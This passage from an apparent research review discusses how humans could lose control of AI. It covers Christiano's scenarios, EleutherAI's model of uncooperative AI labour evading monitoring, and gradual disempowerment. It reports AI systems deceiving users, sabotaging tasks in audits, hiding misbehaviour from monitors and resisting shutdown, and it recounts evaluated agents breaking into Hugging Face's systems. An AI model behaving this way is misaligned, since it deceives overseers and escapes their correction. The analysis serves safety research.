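Christiano's slow decline is largely what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. The breakdown is what they call active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the same distinction but defines loss of control as the time when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. By that definition, developers could lose control long before the outcome was settled, and they might still regain it.

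Definitions of loss of control based on severity fit Christiano's account less well. Stix and colleagues separate bounded loss of control from strict loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction. *Signals in the Noise* describes the bounded kind as severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain. Christiano's outcomes can be permanent and still leave people alive, with their values as one weak influence among many. Such an outcome fits neither category, because it is permanent but does not end in extinction, yet it would certainly end the critical period.

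Christiano expected some warnings. An automated company might run off with its customers' money, or a law enforcement system might seize resources and resist its own shutdown. But people may respond only to a clear and fairly large failure, and if they are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, borrows Ernest Hemingway's line "Gradually, and then suddenly" to describe how people might lose control of AI.

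Researchers have looked for earlier signs. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* tests an AI system for misaligned motives and for the ability to cause harm and to continue despite monitoring. These tests could identify a dangerous system before it escapes. They are less suited to Christiano's account, in which the danger comes from many systems together and no single one has to look dangerous.

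### EleutherAI's model

EleutherAI, a research group known for its open-source language models, published a mathematical model of these dynamics in 2026. David Johnston directed the work and was the main author, with substantial help from Claude and ChatGPT. Johnston uses the model to study whether the AI that builds the next generation of AI will become mostly cooperative or mostly uncooperative with human oversight. He presents it as a proof of concept for part of an early warning system.

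The model divides the AI labour that goes into building more AI into an uncooperative share, q_u, and a cooperative share, q_c, which add up to 1. Labour is uncooperative if a sufficiently mature later audit would flag the behaviour involved and that behaviour tends to produce the same behaviour in successor systems. All other AI labour counts as cooperative and is also treated as tending to reproduce itself. The division applies to tasks, so a system that misbehaves on 5 per cent of its tasks contributes 5 per cent of its labour to the uncooperative share.

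The pool of uncooperative labour grows in two ways. One is leakage, in which people or cooperative AI systems accidentally produce uncooperative behaviour, for instance through an oversight in training. The other is self-propagation, in which uncooperative labour produces more uncooperative labour. The model includes no leakage in the other direction, because Johnston thinks accidents are unlikely to make AI more cooperative.

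Developers push back by finding and fixing misbehaviour. The model tracks their progress with three stocks:

| Stock | What it contains |
|---|---|
| b | Misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed |
| s | Misbehaviour that they have documented and fixed |
| e | Sources of misbehaviour that their monitoring does not cover |

The stock e grows partly because uncooperative AI avoids detection, and partly because larger and more complicated systems are harder to observe even when nothing is hiding. The observed fraction is the share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers, and the fixed fraction is the share that developers can actually stop:

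O_obs = (b + s)/(b + s + e)

O_fix = s/(b + s + e)

If b = 2, s = 3 and e = 5, the observed fraction is 5/10 = 0.5 and the fixed fraction is 3/10 = 0.3. If developers fix everything they have documented, b falls to 0 and s rises to 5, so the fixed fraction reaches 0.5. It cannot go higher until monitoring improves, because developers cannot fix what they have not found. If e then doubles to 10 while b and s stay the same, both fractions fall to 1/3.

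### How the uncooperative share changes

The central equation is

q_u′ = γ(F_u/F − q_u)

Here F is all the new labour that people and AI produce, and F_u is the uncooperative part. The existing uncooperative share, q_u, moves towards F_u/F, the uncooperative share of new labour. If q_u is 5 per cent and 8 per cent of new labour is uncooperative, q_u rises. The constant γ sets how quickly new systems change the mix, and Johnston chose 1.75 based on how often companies release major models.

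The rate of change q_u′ is measured per unit of growth in AI labour rather than per unit of time, and one unit is about a 2.7-fold increase. With γ at 1.75, the gap between 5 and 8 per cent initially raises the share by about 5 percentage points per unit, and the rise slows as the gap closes.

Working through the equations with Johnston's central values shows why the share might rise even if developers become no more careless. At the start, people supply five times as much AI-building labour as AI does. Both people and cooperative AI leak at a rate of 6.2 per cent, uncooperative labour reproduces itself as well as cooperative labour does, and developers can stop 28 per cent of misbehaviour. The table compares this with a later time when human labour is negligible, keeping the existing uncooperative share at 5 per cent:

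| | Human labour 5, AI labour 1 | AI labour 1, human labour negligible |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 0.369 | 0.059 |
| Self-propagation | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Uncooperative labour left after fixes | 0.302 | 0.078 |
| Total new labour | 5.92 | 0.98 |
| Uncooperative share of new labour | 5.1% | 8.0% |

At first, the uncooperative share of new labour is almost the same as that of existing labour, so little changes. Human labour leaks, but it adds nothing to self-propagation, and it dilutes the role of uncooperative AI. As AI does more of the work, this dilution disappears and new labour becomes less cooperative than existing labour.

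### The central run

In the model's central run, AI labour doubles every five months and equals human labour after about a year. At this point, called parity, taking the AI away would roughly halve the rate of progress in AI development.

The uncooperative share starts at 5 per cent. It passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after parity, when AI labour is ten times human labour. It passes 20 per cent more than five years after parity and eventually settles near 25 per cent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 per cent as high risk, but describes this threshold as somewhat arbitrary.

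Because the important parameters are uncertain, Johnston also ran the model many times with values drawn from wide ranges. About 35 per cent of these runs ended below the 10 per cent line. Those that ended above 20 per cent usually got there much sooner than the central run:

| Runs that end above 20 per cent | AI labour as a multiple of human labour on passing 20 per cent | Time after parity |
|---|---|---|
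| Fastest tenth | About 1 | Around parity |
| Fastest quarter | 2 or less | Within about 5 months |
| Median | About 10 | About 1.4 years |
| Slowest quarter | More than 200 | More than 3 years |

A further 12 per cent of the high-risk runs never reach 20 per cent and settle somewhere above 10.

The dates depend on the assumed doubling time, for which Johnston gives a range of three to seven months. Going from parity to ten times human labour takes 3.3 doublings, so the 1.4 years could be as little as ten months or almost two years. The speed of AI growth multiplies cooperative and uncooperative production equally, so it cancels out of the equations for their shares. A fast takeoff therefore passes through the same sequence of shares as a slow one, but leaves people less time to react. The sequence would depend on speed if some steps, such as human decisions about training, took a fixed number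 of weeks however fast AI grew.

### No decisive moment

In the model, the share does not jump at parity, and the forces that decide the outcome act both before parity and long afterwards. The handover of AI development from people to AI is also gradual. It takes years, and people have to manage it throughout. If the model is right, the date of AGI would therefore be a poor marker for the end of the critical period, and so would the date on which a company announced that AI now did most of its research.

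No particular value of the uncooperative share is a natural marker either. In the central run, the share crosses 10 per cent and 20 per cent almost four years apart, and it never crosses 30 per cent. Zack Davis's objection to putting a single date on a gradual decline applies here too.

The central run also has no obvious point of no return. Johnston estimates that about three times as much monitoring effort would keep the share below 10 per cent. Making the same increase in the model after the share has reached 25 per cent still brings it down to just under 10 per cent, though slowly. The model leaves out the possibility that a real uncooperative workforce of that size would resist the attempt. Johnston considers the model reliable only while there is much more cooperative than uncooperative labour, so it cannot show where recovery becomes impossible.

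In the model, lowering the initial uncooperative share or making human developers leak less does not keep that share below 10 per cent in the central run, because it later converges on the same path. An alignment project completed before parity helps only if its effect lasts, for example by making later AI systems leak less or by permanently improving monitoring. Johnston concludes that aiming to reach the handover "in good shape" is a mistake and that people need systems that can keep repairing themselves. If this is right, alignment work should remain useful well after AI has taken over most of the research.

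However, the change is smooth partly because Johnston holds the rates of leakage and self-propagation constant, and a model with constant rates will usually change smoothly. If leakage suddenly jumps, the model produces an abrupt failure. Letting the rates vary over time also worsens the outcomes, because a bad period can do lasting damage while a good one adds little safety. The proportion of runs that stay below 10 per cent falls from 35 per cent to between 25 and 29 per cent with moderate variation, and to between 20 and 27 per cent with large variation.

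The model therefore shows that people could lose control continuously, without a decisive event. It is weak evidence that they would, because Johnston assumed most of what makes the loss continuous. But in Christiano's own account, the gradual decline leads to a sudden collapse, and EleutherAI's equations include nothing like a war that causes thousands of systems to fail in a week.

### How well the evidence supports the numbers

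The starting share of 5 per cent comes from two estimates. OpenAI's monitors found deception in 4.8 per cent of o3's production traffic and 1.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's. Google DeepMind's audits found Gemini models sabotaging their work in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated coding and research tasks. Johnston chose 2.5 per cent as the observed rate and assumed that monitoring detects half of all misbehaviour, which gives 5 per cent.

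Both steps are uncertain. DeepMind's figure fell to fractions of a per cent in more natural scenarios, but models are known to cheat more on hard problems, which are probably more common in AI research. The observed fraction is based on artificial tests, in which monitors caught 30 to 90 per cent of hidden side tasks, and on a loose comparison with cybersecurity, where organisations discover about 43 per cent of intrusions themselves.

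The estimate for the speed of repair has a better basis, because scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months in five recent documents that Anthropic published alongside its models. Johnston also assumed that a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as effective at hiding misbehaviour as a unit of cooperative labour is at finding it, but he admits that he has no strong reason to prefer a factor of 2 over a factor of 10.

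The model's most important assumption is that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. Today misbehaviour rarely passes from one AI system to the next, but Johnston expects this to become more common. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5 per cent instead of 25 per cent. A reader who doubts that AI will pass on its faults can therefore accept the rest of the model and still expect a safe outcome. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* (2026), a non-technical companion, says the most important thing to understand is the arrival of misbehaviour that no longer depends on human help.

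It is also unclear how well such misbehaviour would spread once it could. Johnston assumes that it would spread as well as cooperative behaviour, with a wide range in both directions, but Dan Hendrycks has argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that uncooperative AI would probably spread better. The share would stay below 10 per cent if misbehaviour spread about 30 per cent less well, or if the rate of leakage from AI were halved. Slightly less favourable assumptions lead to full takeover, so the central figure of 25 per cent lies between very different outcomes.

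The model's starting date may also be outdated. Johnston estimated that AI speeds up human AI developers by about 20 per cent, heavily discounting the 50 per cent gain that Anthropic's staff had reported. Staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output, which is not the same as a gain in research speed. But if AI already doubles the rate of progress at a leading company, that company has reached parity about a year earlier than in the model.

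The model also assumes that policy never changes. In it, companies do not spend more on safety when they see more misbehaviour, and governments do nothing. This makes its forecasts too pessimistic if people respond to warnings, as OpenAI did when it paused a model in the summer of 2026. The model is too optimistic in assuming that fixes never affect cooperative behaviour by mistake. In practice, false alarms would increase the downsides of strong safeguards.

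The model's most serious gap for alignment research is that it has no good way to represent a breakthrough. It treats safety work as finding and fixing faults one after another. Without better monitoring, even extremely fast fixing cannot bring the uncooperative share below about 8 per cent. But if a new method stopped AI systems from leaking at all, and the other central values were unchanged, the equations imply that the share would halve with about every two doublings of AI labour. Johnston did not estimate what such a method would cost, because he had no data on this from past safety work.

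### Warning signs

In the model, observed misbehaviour usually rises when true misbehaviour does, because new uncooperative labour takes time to affect monitoring, and its effect is at first small compared with that of growing complexity. In the central run, true misbehaviour rises from 5 to 25 per cent. By then developers would observe only about a third of it, so they would see a smaller rise, from 2.5 to about 8 per cent.

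EleutherAI tested a simple rule on 900 runs, which compares observed misbehaviour with today's level:

| When developers check | Runs that end below 10 per cent if the observed rate is no higher than today | Runs that end below 10 per cent if it is higher |
|---|---|---|
| At parity | 60% | 29% |
| When AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

Without any check, the figure is 35 per cent. The rule is therefore useful but far from decisive. These percentages imply that only about a fifth of all runs give the reassuring result at parity, and that about two-thirds of the runs that end well show more misbehaviour at parity than today. A government that treated every rise as proof of coming disaster would often be wrong. Waiting makes the check more reliable, but AI labour takes almost a year to grow from parity to five times human labour. In the fastest quarter of the bad runs, the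 share passes 20 per cent within five months.

A low rate of observed misbehaviour never proves that a run is safe, because for every good run in the sample, Johnston found a bad run whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of it indefinitely. Evidence of danger can be more conclusive, because by the point of parity, a third of the runs differ from every good run by more than one percentage point.

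The signal could be weaker than in the model if Christiano is right about influence-seeking systems. In the model, uncooperative labour misbehaves steadily, so monitoring catches some of the misbehaviour. The systems Christiano describes do useful work until a crisis changes their incentives. If they rarely misbehave before then, monitors would find little, and the observed rate of misbehaviour could stay low until recovery was impossible.

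Sudden failures should be easier to see. If AI systems abruptly became much less cooperative, the observed rate of misbehaviour would rise before they could affect monitoring. Johnston compared two versions of a world that ends in near-total takeover. In one, based on *AI 2027*, leakage jumps to 90 per cent when Agent-4 arrives, and observed misbehaviour shows a clear hump. In the other, leakage is constant, the uncooperative share is close to 40 per cent today, and monitoring covers only about 7 per cent of misbehaviour. There is no obvious warning in this second version, but Johnston considers such poor monitoring implausible. Even with a visible hump, recovery would not be easy. At 90 per cent leakage, developers would have to be about 30 times as effective as they are now at both monitoring and fixing to keep the uncooperative share just above 10 per cent.

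The model also predicts that, if policy stays the same, the trend in observed misbehaviour will bend upwards as AI takes over from human developers. This is a useful test because OpenAI's deception figures have recently been falling. If Johnston is right, researchers should also find more cases of one AI system or session passing its misbehaviour on to another.

One prediction is that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same old model. Anthropic's published scores generally fit this, but the evidence is modest because Anthropic changed both the tests and the AI models that judge the results, and stricter judges could produce the same pattern. If audits of an old model eventually stopped finding anything new, developers would have a good estimate of how much it had misbehaved and how much they had missed at the time.

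Johnston therefore recommends that companies keep their old models, tests and records of AI development so that auditors can examine them later. The results would always lag behind current systems, which is a serious drawback if the share can pass 20 per cent within months. Developers could reduce that risk by building new AI with older systems whose behaviour they know well, instead of their newest ones.

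## Control lost after deployment although the systems obey: gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system did what its operator asked. Companies, governments and audiences would keep choosing AI over people because it is cheaper or better, until people had little influence left. Unlike Christiano's scenarios, this one does not require AI systems to pursue bad proxies or seek influence for themselves.

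"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. People can therefore strike, emigrate or refuse to serve, and those in charge have to take this into account. Once AI can do the same jobs, those in charge no longer have to consider whether people will withdraw their work.

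*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the argument, summarises how this would happen. In the economy, AI replaces both workers and economic decision-makers. In culture, AI-generated content changes which ideas spread, possibly by exploiting people's psychological weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an effective bureaucracy that leaves citizens no way to take part.

Another critic, Tom Davidson, finds the point about culture persuasive. He explains in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that past cultures had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. A society whose ideology ruined its workers would fall behind its rivals. If AI does the work, such an ideology could spread without weakening the society.

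A loss in one area weakens people's defences in the others. People who have lost their wages could ask the government to tax AI and share the proceeds, but the government would have less reason to listen. They could try to win over other voters, but they would be competing with AI for those voters' attention and would have less money to spend than before.

### From wages to political power

Wages are linked to political power partly through taxes. Most European countries tax labour more heavily than capital, so automation shifts income towards capital, where it is taxed less. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimated the effect for the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. The economy grows by 12 per cent, but if public services keep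 pace with demand, the budget deficit before interest rises by nearly 1 percentage point of total value added. If governments hold services constant in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 points.

These are modest changes, and wages rise in the model. An example with invented numbers shows what much more automation could do. Suppose the government takes 40 per cent of labour income and 20 per cent of capital income:

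| | Before AI | Partial automation | Near-complete automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 150 | 400 |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Tax from labour | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 18 | 72 |
| Labour's share of tax revenue | 75% | 57% | 18% |

The government ends up with almost three times as much revenue, so it can easily afford to look after its citizens. But it no longer depends on them. Before AI, a general strike would have cost it at least three-quarters of its revenue. By the last stage, that falls to less than a fifth, provided the machines could run without the strikers. The government would also gain less from schools and hospitals that keep people fit for work.

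Automating the government itself would weaken citizens further. A government normally needs many officials to carry out an unpopular order, and some of them may refuse or tell the press. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, has described the danger of AI tax inspectors that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government sent them after its opponents.

Oil states are the usual evidence that governments neglect citizens whose labour they do not need. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use by the token (the unit of text that language models process), cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries better illustrate a different danger, in which a government shares its wealth but gives citizens little say. Norway is a counterexample, since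 it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The strength of a country's institutions when the new income arrives therefore probably matters a great deal.

A falling labour share also need not make workers poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised economies it examined, so a technology that reduced the share would raise wages. The paper still warns of political dangers if workers do not own much of the capital. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends less on the level of wages than on whether anyone with power still needs the people who earn them.

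### Why neither marker fits

AGI has no special role in this process. Governments and companies could stop depending on people in one occupation after another, and in some occupations this could happen before any AI system was general. AGI could also arrive years before companies adopted it widely, and workers would keep most of their bargaining power until then.

Loss of control is also an awkward marker of when the critical period ends, at least if it means that AI systems escape human direction. A bank could still switch off its lending system, and a ministry could still correct its benefits system. But neither could do much about the direction of the economy, and either might fall behind its rivals if it went back to human staff. In the terms of *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, people lose their influence over the world but keep their control of AI systems.

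Whether people keep control depends largely on whom the systems obey. In a reply to Davidson's essay, Kulveit wrote that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument still work if AI "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well. He expects institutions to align their AI with their own interests rather than those of the people nominally in charge. If a government's AI serves the state as an organisation, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, and if it serves the president personally, the republic could become a dictatorship. Better techniques for making AI obey would not help in either case.

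### Alignment research and institutional reform

The critical period for alignment could therefore end in success while institutional reform is still urgent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "Phase 2" problem in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, but gradual disempowerment is a danger even if they succeed. He adds that "gradual" is relative, and the whole process might take only a few years.

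However, the chance to reform institutions could disappear before researchers solve alignment. *Position* urges governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Suppose citizens can force through a tax reform only while labour provides at least half of tax revenue, and labour's share falls below half in year 8. If researchers only learn in year 12 how to make AI reliably obey its operators, anyone who waited until then to pursue tax reform would still need it but would be four years too late to force it through.

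Technical and institutional work overlap if alignment means more than obedience to an operator. Bengio and colleagues' definition allows for alignment with the intentions of society as a whole. Institutions would then have to decide what society wants and make companies comply. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects safe AI to perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competition would stop companies from using a solution even after researchers had found one. In that case, technical work to narrow the performance gap would still be valuable.

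### Damage that accumulates

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already questioned the assumption that an existential catastrophe must happen at a particular moment. Toby Ord, for example, had defined such a catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or permanent decline. In the accumulative view, by contrast, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses, which researchers usually treat as social harms, separate from existential risk.

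The process Kulveit and colleagues describe is also incremental, but it need not end in collapse. It could produce a rich and orderly society that people no longer influence. Kasirzadeh's version has a triggering event that historians could date, but that date would be a poor deadline because most of the useful work would belong to earlier years. Much of that work would be on banks, elections or power grids, and unrelated to alignment.

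*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that both accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside human decline. The objection seems stronger against Kasirzadeh, because disruptions that cripple markets and governments would probably also interrupt the investment, electricity and chip supplies that AI needs. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the economy keeps growing and can keep paying for better AI. Even in Kasirzadeh's account, though, a weakened society could still collapse after AI progress stopped.

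Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published in July 2026, goes further and considers a disaster with no main cause. He groups the ways AI could turn out very badly into five overlapping families: catastrophic misuse, misalignment and loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries, and what he calls a "hot mess", in which many problems that would each be survivable combine into a disaster. Barak guesses that if the transition to AGI goes badly, it will be through a hot mess. He compares this to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict. He expects a good outcome overall, and says that the year in his title could as well be 2035 or 2040.

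His example begins with job losses that people blame on AI. Public anger slows the construction of data centres, so computing power becomes scarce and AI companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and restricts new models to AI research and national security. Rumours spread about what these secret models can do, encouraged by one or two cases in which a model acts in the outside world without permission. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead, and is tempted to strike first.

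People make all the important decisions in this story. The point after which they could no longer avoid war is neither the arrival of AGI nor a loss of control over AI. Better alignment would have helped at several points, by preventing the unauthorised actions and perhaps by making officials less afraid of public models, but so would unemployment insurance or an agreement with China. Barak also warns that a measure against one danger can increase another. For instance, restricting the best models to a few trusted users might hinder terrorists but would concentrate power.

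### Whether owners and voters would keep their power

Davidson's main objection is that humans will still own capital. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to these owners, and AI could invest on their behalf. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between them might push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could tax anything above that. He accepts that most people could lose their economic power in this way, but says the owners of capital would become extremely powerful. He guesses that all humans losing power despite a technical solution to alignment is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

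Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them, so people without wages rely more on the state. A co-author added that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might. These replies show how vulnerable most people would be, but they do not answer Davidson's question, which was why the richest owners or the heads of government would lose power too.

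Kulveit used the British monarchy to show how people in high office could lose power. Medieval kings could decide customs duties and spend the money. Today His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, and he has almost no say in it. A commenter answered that English kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later monarchs gave up what remained after seeing what had happened to others, including Louis XVI of France. On this reading, the history of monarchy resembles a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by surrender elsewhere, more than a gradual loss of power.

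The same commenter thought persuasion had played a part, because aristocrats read writers such as Voltaire and sometimes came to agree with them. AI might also persuade people to give up power. But Voltaire was much wittier than the monarchy's few defenders, whereas AI would make witty writing easy for either side to produce. Even if only 1 per cent of AI-generated content favoured humans, it might be about as engaging as the rest, and people could choose the message they preferred.

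Voters might also defend themselves through elections. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a legal structure for AI agents called the A-corp, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Barak similarly thinks that a permanent underclass could not last in a functioning democracy. He expects AI-driven growth to pay for a larger safety net while reducing the deficit. Bastani and colleagues' results suggest that growth alone would not be enough. If tax rates stay the same, the deficit falls only if public services shrink as a share of the economy, so voters would have to either accept that smaller share or still have enough power to get taxes changed.

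Barak is less sure that democracy will keep functioning. Legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive, so they may be unable to check the executive's power. He wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have access to strong AI, and he does not want to rely on the good character of the government's own systems. He argues that an AI in a classified setting has too little information about the outside world to recognise an illegitimate seizure of power, and that democracies should not want AI to make that judgement anyway.

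### Whether AI advisers would be enough

If alignment succeeds, people could ask their own AI whether they are losing power and what to do about it. Davidson thinks this is a strong defence for the leaders of the main countries and AI companies. There are few of them, they have strong reasons to want truthful advice, and they will deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay was unsure why this idea did not reassure Kulveit and colleagues. They might doubt that everyone would get such an adviser, or that advisers would be enough.

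One of the paper's co-authors took the second position in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. If everyone gets an AI representative, companies and states will get them too, and can afford better ones. In the essay's example, individuals start with 60 per cent of the power to pursue goals in the world, and companies and states with 20 per cent each. If AI doubles what individuals can do but makes companies and states five times as effective, their power goes from 60, 20 and 20 to 120, 100 and 100, and the individuals' share falls to 37.5 per cent.

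The essay gives two reasons why AI would help organisations more than individuals. First, a company now relies on human brains, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit it, but someone with a cheap AI model would probably lose to a company running the best model with far more computing power. Second, a company's AI systems could share information and follow one strategy, whereas millions of personal AI representatives would have different aims. The author thinks these representatives are worth having, but that people also need a state committed to preserving their power. One commenter proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative to debate in a kind of parliament. This would prevent the imbalance between citizens, as long as the state running the parliament continued to act in their interests.

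Even good advice may not lead to good decisions. Another co-author asked why political leaders today so often appoint and listen to bad advisers. Davidson himself worked out a scenario in which people prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths, and anyone who warns about the trend seems to be attacking everyone else. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely.

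### Whether the problem can wait

Davidson also argued that much of the work on gradual disempowerment could wait, because a gradual process, unlike a sudden takeover, would give people time to see what was going wrong and use better AI to fix it. If he is right, an hour of this work is worth less today than it would be in ten years.

This assumes that people will still be able to act on what they learn. In the tax example, as labour's share of revenue falls, the evidence becomes clearer but citizens become less able to force a change. Barak notes that governments responded to Covid within weeks but have responded sluggishly to climate change. He fears that the danger from AI may look more like climate change, spread out and politically contested until it suddenly becomes acute.

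Another objection concerns imperfectly aligned AI, which does not seek power but does not quite serve people's interests either. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive in this case, but doubts that such a state would last. Millions of AIs could research alignment for years during the process. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation would be better aligned than the last. If they were not, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. Barak independently expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink, because staying level would require an unlikely balance. In EleutherAI's central run, however, the uncooperative share eventually levels off. Stable partial misalignment is therefore possible in principle, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

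### Whether a voluntary transfer counts as a loss

People may hand over control because they want to. Davidson thinks this could be very good, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might make better decisions by humans' own standards. He compares leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. One commenter on the essay about AI representatives was content with a future in which AI treats people like pets, which live quite well despite being totally dependent.

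*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, and they have no realistic way to restore it. Under this test, it doesn't matter whether people consented to the loss. For example, a country that lets AI manage its electricity grid has not lost control if its engineers can take over again. But if the engineers have retired and nobody has trained replacements, the country may have lost control of the grid, even though every citizen approved and the energy minister could still be in office and signing every order.

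People might deliberately make a transfer of control irrevocable. For example, two rival states could put their armed forces under an AI that enforces a treaty, and the treaty would be credible only if neither could take its forces back. Such a transfer would end the critical period when it took effect, and whether it ended in success or failure would depend on how well people had aligned the AI beforehand. A transfer that people can reverse leaves the period open unless they lose the will to reverse it, as happens at the soft point of no return.

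People's consent is also weak evidence that transferring control to AI is good for them. Kulveit argues that economists usually take preferences as given, but culture largely creates them. If AI produces most of the culture, people may come to welcome a transfer they would once have refused. A co-author also worries about deliberate bargains. A powerful person might accept a century of wealth and influence in return for letting AI take over their domain afterwards. If enough people made such deals, anyone who refused would fall behind, and future generations would live with a result they had not agreed to.

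### Attempts to measure it

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment of individuals in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They counted a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs were false, their value judgements did not reflect their own values, or their actions went against those values. Because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and in a validation test over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

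Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or invented information, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would still be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages in full and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, which is probably an underestimate because people may never return to say so.

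Two findings fit the idea that people might welcome disempowerment. First, users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, although Anthropic adds that users tended to rate these conversations poorly when they appeared to have acted on the advice. Second, in feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to rise, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and a change in who gives feedback could explain the rise.

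The study provides little evidence on whether people are losing control of institutions. A person could use AI wisely every day and still lose their job and political influence to it. Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection between how individuals use AI and this wider loss of control. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their members' values less well, economic and cultural life could drift away from human values while people still do much of the work.

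Statistics on AI adoption do not establish whether people have been disempowered either. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many would welcome the help. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its merged code, but this figure does not show whether the company's engineers could still change direction or do without Claude. The essay recommends combining such figures with interviews and other social research.

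Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, asks in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) how people would notice that they were losing their agency. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), he and his RAND colleague Moon recommend that organisations track how many humans belong to "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to decide something. Suppose a committee has seven votes and decides by majority. If AI systems cast three of the votes, they need at least one human to agree with them. If they cast four, they can decide everything by themselves. Each replacement looks like a small change, but the fourth takes away the humans' ability to block a decision. An organisation that kept count would notice this in advance, at least where the votes were formal. The loss would be harder to notice if humans cast all seven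 votes and four of them always followed the same AI's advice.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could go back to having people make its decisions if it had to. To do so, it would need to keep people with the right expertise, the knowledge of how the institution works, and the means to deliberate. A hospital or ministry could test this by switching its AI off for a day.

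## Both markers tested in 2026: claims of general intelligence and the Hugging Face breach

The two candidate markers for the end of the critical period, AGI and loss of human control, seemed to arrive within two months of each other in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, senior figures at OpenAI and Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. Developers kept correcting their models after both events, so neither ended the critical period. But the two episodes show how difficult it is to recognise AGI or loss of control, which makes either hard to use as a deadline.

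### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) quotes him more fully as saying that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model.

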